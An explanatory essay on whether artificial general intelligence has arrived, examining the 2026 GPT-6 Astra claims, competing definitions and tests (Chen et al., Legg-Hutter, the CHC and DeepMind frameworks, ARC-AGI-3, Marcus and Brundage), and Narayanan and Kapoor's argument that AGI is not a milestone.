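# Is artificial general intelligence coming, and should we ask by defining it or by measuring its effects?

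## What AGI means and the two ways of asking about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human mental ability. While a chess program only plays chess, an AGI could draft a contract, pick up an unfamiliar card game, plan a house move, do the household accounts and learn a new job. People disagree about nearly everything else to do with the term, including whether such a system already exists.

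The disagreement intensified in September 2026. On the 3rd, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. Astra is a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, write code and do much else. It also works as an agent, meaning a model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, posted that AGI had arrived.

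Brockman and Huang were both less firm than the headlines suggested. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When someone asked him whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* takes that remark from the trade site The New Stack. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted just before the launch, he thought the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. Huang had already declared in March that AGI had arrived, and in late August he told investors that the milestone was senseless. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares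 AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* gives the chronology, and its title suggests that he had a commercial motive.

The bigger problem is that nobody could check either claim. The AGI Society, a research association, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no definition, test or threshold in either. Other verdicts from around the same time varied widely. The consultancy Forrester agreed that AGI is here, by a definition it had written in August 2025, but judged it "just barely competent" in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Google DeepMind's position was that AGI is close, which implies it isn't here yet, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but allowed that it was "sort of" here, as quoted in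 Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. They all had much the same public evidence about what the models can do, so a good part of the disagreement comes from what each of them means by AGI.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is from 1997, when Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, presented a paper called "Nanotechnology and International Security". According to Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*, he worried that new technology might lead to catastrophic weapons. The people who later made the term popular did not know of his paper.

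The term "artificial general intelligence" came from a search for a book title. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", was bound to annoy colleagues, so Goertzel emailed friends asking for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel admits that he did not love it. But the obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He also concedes that "general" is a stretch, since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Goertzel dates the book's publication to 2005, and IBM's *What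 is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates the term's popularisation to 2007.

The term "artificial general intelligence" was partly a complaint about how narrow AI research had become, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Research in the late 1990s focused largely on single tasks, especially chess, and some researchers wanted to return to the old goal of a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who was working in the field at the time, took the term as a put-down of everyone whose work was supposedly too narrow, and points out that some of that work later contributed to more general AI.

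People later dropped physical tasks from the common definitions of AGI, as software improved at almost everything on a screen while robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks and then, according to Mitchell, the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, replaces "most" with *all*, which sets a far higher bar. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If she is right, the threshold can shift without any change in the machine. OpenAI has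 also used a looser wording, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked in response which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

### Three kinds of definition

Definitions of AGI differ first of all in where they tell an observer to look.

Some definitions of AGI depend on what happens inside the system. Goertzel's early definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as well as the ability to solve varied problems and learn new ones. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the term's shifting meanings, notes how ambitious this is. A machine that passed every exam but had no grasp of its own workings would not qualify. The definition is also very hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure a system's self-understanding.

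Behavioural definitions judge a system by what it does, regardless of how it works inside. In 1950, Alan Turing set aside the question of whether a machine is intelligent and asked whether a person talking to it could tell it from a human. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence more generally in 2008 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In practice, researchers test behaviour with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but a benchmark covers only the tasks in it. Astra came close to a perfect score in one setup on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle worlds, but the foundation behind the benchmark said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

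Still others go by AI's effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation Open Philanthropy funded work on AI risk, preferred to speak of "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such an AI might lack many human abilities and still count. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly used a cruder measure of this kind, $100 billion in profits. Definitions like these avoid arguments about what intelligence is, but nobody can confirm a change on the scale of the industrial revolution until it is well under way.

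The charter's wording could refer to a system's behaviour or to its effects. A system might outperform humans at most valuable work in a trial, with sample jobs and expert graders, or the change might show up in who gets hired and paid. These could happen years apart. More broadly, a *cognitive definition* of AGI is based on the system's mental abilities, and an *economic definition* is based on the paid work it can do or the money it can earn.

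How capable a system must be to count as AGI is a separate question from how broad it must be. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while people could ask the first large language models about almost anything, even though the models could barely hold a conversation. Musser gives this example in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* and finds that people have lately conflated the two dimensions, so many who say "AGI" mean something well above the human level.

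Legg has proposed a scale with three levels, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. *Minimal AGI* is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. *Full AGI* covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. *Superintelligence* is AI far beyond human ability across practically all mental work. No human covers the whole range that full AGI requires, so a system that did would outstrip any single person.

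Legg also proposes a test for AGI. The system must first pass a large suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people then get full access to every detail of it and spend months looking for something ordinary that it cannot do. If they find nothing, it qualifies. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra had no trivial failures of a kind an eight-year-old would avoid. One solid example would be enough for Astra to fail Legg's test. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a different test. In his "Einstein Test", as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'*, a system that knows only the physics of 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity. Almost everyone alive would fail that, so it is a test for something near full AGI, and a system could fail it while comfortably meeting the minimal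 standard. Someone who says AGI is here and someone who says it is years away may both be right if they are talking about different points on the scale.

### From capability to impact

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI and a system met it, nothing would have changed yet outside the laboratory. *Capability* is what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into everyday use, along with the changes in products, skills and organisations that this requires. *Impact* is the resulting change in the world, such as in output, jobs, wages and how much students learn.

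Bookkeeping illustrates the gap. OpenAI says Astra can fill in a draft US tax return from a wage statement, and *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) lists online forms, spreadsheets and customer records among the things Astra can operate. Suppose a successor can keep the complete books of a plumbing company with forty staff. It matches payments to invoices, chases overdue invoices, checks the ledger against the bank statement and files the taxes, and in a trial it makes fewer mistakes than the company's bookkeeper.

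Until a firm adopts this system, it won't save anyone time or eliminate any jobs. First, the owner has to hear of it and trust it, and someone has to give it access to the bank account. Someone also has to decide who pays if it files a wrong return, and whether to give the bookkeeper new duties or lay them off. These steps take time, and test scores don't measure them. Even after thousands of firms have adopted the system, its effects could take different forms. The plumbing company might lay off its bookkeeper and save a salary, or it might keep the bookkeeper and finally collect the money customers owe it, in which case the effect would appear in revenue rather than employment.

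More capable AI can shorten the middle of this chain. Brockman argues that until recently companies needed a custom connector for each program they wanted an AI to use, and that an agent that uses a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does can avoid much of that work. He grants in the Stratechery interview that firms will still need guardrails, oversight and a record of what the agents do. Adoption has been slow so far. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, released a trial version of a computer-using agent in 2024, but in September 2026 Forlini wrote that the idea was still not a mainstream part of how most people work on a computer. Some of that delay is probably because the early agents were much less capable than Astra.

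Economists would recognise the pattern from general-purpose technologies, which can be used in many industries, keep improving, and lead their users to invent things of their own. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples, and electricity took decades to spread.

### Two questions that can come apart

The first question is whether AGI is here, near or far, which depends on how we define it and on evidence about AI's capabilities. The second is whether the answer matters more than AI's measurable effects on companies, work and society. That requires evidence of those effects, and it may turn out that the first question is a distraction.

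The two questions can have different answers. The unused bookkeeping system is very capable but has no impact. A cheap tool that only sorts receipts could change the profession if every bookkeeper in the country used it, but no one would call it AGI. Expectations of AGI can also have effects. Musser writes that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment. That money buys chips and data centres now, whether or not AGI ever arrives. An economist who measured only this spending would find a large effect but learn very little about how capable the systems are.

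The first question is still worth asking because effects appear only after the capability does. A government that waited for displaced bookkeepers to appear in the unemployment figures would be responding to a capability that had existed for years.

The weeks after the Astra launch show how little a single observation can decide. jasmi.news had predicted that some company would one day declare AGI, people would argue online about whether it counted, and the outside world would look basically the same as the day before. Siegler, writing on launch day, also expected nothing to change overnight. If diffusion takes years, the world would have looked the same just after the launch whether Brockman was right or wrong about Astra.

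## Are today's systems already generally intelligent?

The claim that AGI is already here predates Astra by almost three years. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in an essay that it had arrived, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a chess engine and a language model each train on a single task, but predicting the next word of any text requires a lot of knowledge about the world. A model that gets good at it, he said, can therefore attempt almost anything a person can put into words. In humans, language is a separate faculty, and some people with brain damage lose the ability to use it but can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation in the models. These arguments support only a claim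 of breadth, since the models of 2023 did many things badly.

In February 2026, the journal Nature published a more complete argument, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. The four work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego.

### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes their article at length.

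They think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, or abilities beyond the human level, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. A physicist who speaks no Mandarin and forgets birthdays is still generally intelligent, so it would be unfair to fail a machine for comparable gaps.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Another group at San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models meet the first two tiers.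 The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they don't demand of a machine because hardly any human has made one.

The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. We judge whether a student understands algebra without examining her brain. If she solves problems she has never seen, explains her steps and does the same in chemistry and history, intelligence explains this better than luck or memorised answers. Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. Anyone who rejects their conclusion must therefore either name a necessary ability that the models lack or explain why the same behaviour is weaker evidence when a machine produces it.

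### Abilities the models might lack

The article answers ten objections, most of which take the first option.

The best-known objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail on truly new problems. This has been a poor prediction of what models fail at. Olympiads set new problems every year, so it is hard to explain the models' gold medals as recombination. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, several philosophers and engineers recast the objection as the claim that models can fill in between examples they have seen but can't go beyond them. One commenter replied that this distinction is hard to apply outside toy cases, because when data have thousands of dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the range of the training examples. Another defended the objection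 but conceded that most of what humans do, including most science, is also filling in.

A second objection is that today's systems have no internal model of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, for example whether a dropped glass would survive if the floor were carpeted. Ali Hasan pointed out on Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, and that they don't address it. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and gives perfect answers without understanding any of them. If Searle is right, correct answers about hypothetical glasses don't show understanding either, so the reply in Nature will only satisfy someone who already thinks that answering well is enough.

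Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. They cite Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien that communicates by radio. Daniel Story found this puzzling because they define AGI by the tasks that humans can do, which is also anthropocentric. An alien without a body might be highly intelligent and still lack motor control, which some people would count among human cognitive abilities. Story is right about the inconsistency, but Chen and colleagues could easily fix it by limiting their definition to non-physical tasks, as many people now do, and claiming correspondingly less.

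The objection that today's models lack agency is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues accept that these models don't form independent goals and typically act only when a user gives them a task, but they deny that this matters, since an oracle that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner replied that *general* intelligence may well require a system to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. The oracle example shows only that some kind of intelligence doesn't need its own goals. Conner complains that Chen and colleagues assert without argument that general intelligence doesn't need them either, and his complaint seems fair.

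A child picks up a concept from a few examples, while a model needs vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues compare two chess masters who are now equally good, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. Elisa Freschi thought this missed the point, because the huge difference in data suggests that the child recognises a pattern while the model relies on volume. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who revived the goal of general AI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn better.

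Two equally skilled chess masters are equally intelligent if intelligence means the skill a system has, but the one who learned faster is more intelligent if it means the ability to acquire skills. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs benchmarks, has defended the second meaning since 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains his view that developers can produce skill with enough training data, so a high score on familiar tasks needn't indicate any general ability to reason.

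Finally, models "hallucinate", which means they state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues respond that people also have false memories and assert them confidently, and that current models hallucinate less than earlier ones did. One commenter on Daily Nous accepted that humans make things up, but said a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge is weak, and her mistakes will probably be in those areas. He thought a language model's errors were unpredictable. Researchers can measure this unpredictability by checking how consistently a model answers the same question. It is a reason to be careful about relying on models, but a weak reason for denying them general intelligence altogether.

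*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects instead that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same thing. The distinction matters in practice because someone could accept that a model is generally intelligent and still deny that it meets the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

### Why the same behaviour might prove less in a machine

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, took the second option. A machine that only looked up replies in an enormous table, which listed a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation, would pass any test at a keyboard. Nobody would think it was intelligent, so intelligence can't simply be a matter of producing the right outputs.

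The table is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence *from* outputs. It would have to be larger than the visible universe, as Maudlin grants, so it isn't a plausible explanation of how any real machine behaves. Maudlin replies that size doesn't matter, because language models now prove that an unintelligent system of manageable size can produce generally good outputs. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

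Maudlin's other argument is better. In a grocery store, a quick glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you knew that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Engineers built language models to produce human-like text, and taking this into account is sensible rather than biased. So identical behaviour can be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. Maudlin leaves open how much weaker, which presumably depends on the test. A correct proof of a new theorem is much harder to fake than small talk, because an imitation that is correct in every step is a proof.

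In *AI and the human mind*, a related reply later published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat humans and language models as comparable black boxes. Scientists don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, and our concept of intelligence comes from the human case, so we have no rival to intelligence as an explanation of human behaviour. But Vannacci thinks the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction is a sufficient explanation for what language models do, so to establish AGI, someone would have to show that this known mechanism can't fully account for the system's behaviour.

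Vannacci is right that we know things about the origin of a model's answers that we don't know about a person's. But the proposed requirement is too strong, because no physical system could meet it once scientists understood the system completely. If neuroscience traced every human thought to the firing of cells, people would fail the same test, and nobody would conclude that they had never been intelligent. "Next-word prediction" describes what a network is trained to do, which tells us little about what it must compute to predict well. Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that they lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

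Two comments on Leiter Reports raise problems that recur when people try to measure general intelligence. In one, the commenter asks what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent. It could be GPT-5, a single conversation with GPT-5 or the whole family of GPT models, and the commenter suspects that the distinctions between these come from marketing. In the other, the commenter complains that models have memory, data and energy that no human has, and likens comparing the two to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and declaring that we have achieved flight.

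Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, came closer to naming a concrete ability that today's systems lack. Law professors who study language models find that the models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter attributes this to the models learning from written opinions, when the reasons that actually decide many appeals are never written down. If he is right, training the models on more opinions won't make them decide cases more like judges.

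### A formula for general intelligence

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence in the first place. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubted on Daily Nous that Turing would have agreed. Turing had a precise idea of a universal *computer*, a machine that can do whatever any other computing machine can do, but it isn't obvious that intelligence has a universal form too. Easwaran thought the best case for one was a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They turned their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

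Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent whose intelligence we want to measure, and Υ(π) is its score. Each μ is an environment, which can be anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a simulated market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, up to a maximum of 1. Σ_μ means we add up the results over every environment a computer could simulate.

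The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight given to each environment. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count most, but there are so many environments that an agent can't score well by mastering only one. A chess program, for example, would score poorly because it gets almost no reward outside chess.

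Nobody can compute this score, partly because there are infinitely many environments, but more fundamentally because no program can calculate K for everything. Suppose one could. We could then use it in a short program that searches through strings of symbols until it finds one with a complexity above a million bits, and prints it. But that program would itself be a description of the string, and far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity couldn't be above a million bits after all. We can find a program that simulates an environment, but in general we can't prove that no shorter one exists.

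Researchers can approximate the measure with a sample of environments, but the result then depends on the sample and on the programming language they use to measure length. The formula defines generality precisely, but it doesn't specify what score counts as human level, so we can't use it to determine whether Astra is general enough.

### Scoring machines on human abilities

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that psychologists have measured general intelligence in people for over a century, while AI researchers have debated it in machines largely without reference to that work. Recently, two frameworks have tried to connect the fields.

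In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of mental abilities. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

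| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage come from tasks such as recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday, or summarising a novel draft it read the day before. Developers work around this weakness by letting a model process a very long text at once, using working memory as a substitute. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they are inefficient and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

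The total depends heavily on which domains are counted. On the first four alone, GPT-5 would have 36 points out of 40, or 90%. A system that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would also get 90%, though Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would in effect have amnesia. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting the full profile of domain scores. People must grade many tasks by hand, so two graders may disagree. A score of 100 would mean mastery of every domain, which is more than a college degree guarantees.

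The project's site lists scores for only these two models. GPT-5 is well behind current systems, so its 57% is a poor guide to what AI can do in December 2026.

The Google DeepMind framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, 2026) also has ten parts, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

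Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an outside party should verify the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and report the ten results as a profile.

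Scoring each faculty separately keeps a high total from obscuring a zero. If a system beats 99% of people at reasoning but only 5% at learning, the results show both. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, while one below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle in some.

The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. The paper reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and describes existing benchmarks as insufficient, so its framework is still a plan for measurement.

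Even with good tests, the result would depend on which people AI was compared with. A system can draft contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers. DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" scale compared AI with people skilled at each task. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a system had to beat half of these people to count as "competent AGI", and the DeepMind researchers' 2025 update still placed current models one level below, at "emerging AGI".

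### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests a much narrower range of abilities than the two frameworks, but unlike them it has recent scores. It comes from ARC Prize, an organisation Chollet co-founded, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark therefore measures how quickly a system learns.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. With no instructions, the player has to find out what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning, and then get through several levels of increasing difficulty. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge is of little use.

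For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a mid-ranked human player needed, among those who finished it, by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the human took 10 moves, an AI that took 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that took 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation caps the score for each level so that one lucky shortcut can't raise the average much.

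The foundation reports that humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person may not finish every one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score on the public games at 48%.

In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness also preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories so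 that Astra could reuse them.

OpenAI had explained in July why this makes such a difference. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models to work with their reasoning intact. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under the standard conditions too, and now publishes both results.

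Press coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score, unlike Astra's, came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large jump in a few months. By November, models from several companies had scores at or near the maximum. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores probably come from the more generous setup, since the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%.

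With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games, and it now accepts that Astra has passed human parity on this measure. This weakens the objection that models learn inefficiently, at least for learning within a task. It doesn't address the objection that models need a huge amount of text beforehand. People also still cost far less. Astra's best run cost roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

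ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this for Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The foundation also believes that leading models absorbed too much about its two earlier benchmarks in training, whether by accident or design. One Gemini model used the benchmark's private code for colours although nobody had given it the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept most of the games secret and made them unlike the public ones. This helps, but outsiders still can't easily tell whether a company has trained a model on thousands of similar games.

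### Four criteria applied to Astra

Another test came up directly after the September declarations. The AGI Society reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The easier tasks include following the plot of a new film and learning the basics of almost any new video game. Others are writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and converting mathematical proofs from prose into a form that a computer can check. The hardest are writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

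| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Human-level conversation and expert-level work in several fields | Very strong in mathematics; conversation tests cover earlier GPT models | Passes, if behaviour is enough |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points across ten domains | No score | Untested |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning new games in as few moves as people | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup | Matches people in one setup; ARC Prize doesn't count this as AGI |
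| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | No score on the full set | Untested |

Few people dispute the facts behind the first verdict. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and Chen and colleagues had already judged weaker models to be generally intelligent. Astra does much less well elsewhere, scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench, for instance, but Chen and colleagues don't require a system to be good at everything. Critics who reject the verdict will do so because of their views about what behaviour can show, so a higher mathematics score won't change their minds.

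The missing facts matter more for the ten-domain score. If Astra got full marks in nine domains and nothing for memory storage, it would have 90 points and would not be AGI. The grader might give it some of the remaining ten points for the notes and condensed histories that helped it so much in ARC-AGI-3, or might dismiss them as another contortion. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, though they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent because she has a calculator. The same decision about what counts as part of the system accounts for the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%.

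The test by Marcus and Brundage is far harder than the others. Three of its ten tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Completing the other seven is not enough to pass, so a system must achieve at least one thing that almost no human can. Like Hassabis's Einstein Test, this test is closer to a test of full AGI than of minimal AGI.

Some evidence bears on individual tasks. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging for the video game task, although commercial games are far richer. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra converted the proof into a form that a computer could check. The proof task requires this kind of work, but for arbitrary proofs rather than a single one. A more capable internal model discovered the solution, and the AGI Society warns against crediting Astra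 with what a different system did. Someone who took "it" to mean OpenAI's models in general would judge the same facts more generously.

Some of the untested items would be easy to test. As a first test of memory storage, someone could tell Astra the plot of an unpublished story on Monday, then ask about it on Thursday in a new conversation without repeating it.

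## The case for measuring impact instead of settling the definition

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that passing any of these tests would matter much. In May 2025 they argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that AGI is not a milestone. They think that if a company announces it has built AGI, by any definition, businesses and governments should continue with whatever plans made sense before the announcement.

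Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and run code as part of its reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor were also defending the thesis of their recently published "AI as Normal Technology", which predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy. The essay was the first of several follow-ups to it.

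### Why AGI might not be a milestone

For the Manhattan Project, building a nuclear weapon was a sensible milestone. Nobody could doubt that an explosion had happened, and the bomb soon helped to end a war and changed relations between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI is the opposite in both respects. Set out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. A technical achievement is a milestone that calls for action only if people can tell when it has happened and it has large effects soon afterwards.
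2. Nobody can tell when AI becomes AGI, because no level of capability differs in any special way from the levels just above and below it.
3. Reaching any such level has no immediate effect on the economy, on the balance of power between countries or on human control over AI.
4. So an announcement that AGI has arrived gives no one a reason to act.

The claim that nobody can tell has held up well. Astra is far more capable than o3, but people argued about it in much the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine a future system with o3's design that always finds the right web page and can download any program it needs, such as a chess engine to win a game of chess. This system might satisfy several definitions of AGI, but it couldn't learn a new skill from experience without retraining, and they expect it would fail badly at many real jobs.

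The claim about economic effects rests on slow diffusion, which adoption data can test. They also argue that no country can keep a lead, because hundreds of thousands of technologists know how to build these models. They put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones when they wrote, and think a few months matter little if the benefits take decades to arrive. They treat control as a separate issue, distinguishing what a system can do from the power people give it.

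Narayanan and Kapoor are less sure about self-improvement. If AI could speed up AI research without limit, some effects might come suddenly, and they want early warning systems for this. But they point out that the usual definitions of AGI don't identify which systems have this ability. A system could count as AGI and be nowhere near improving itself, or be close to improving itself without counting as AGI.

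The weakest step is the first, which the conclusion needs but they never state. Doctors treat high blood pressure even though it has no natural threshold and usually no symptoms, because it predicts strokes years ahead. Similarly, a capability that will take ten years to spread could be a reason to start changing tax law or school curricula now. But the doctor is acting on a reading from an instrument that everyone accepts, and an announcement of AGI without a definition has no such measurement behind it. The objection therefore shows that measurements of capability can be worth acting on, but not that bare announcements are.

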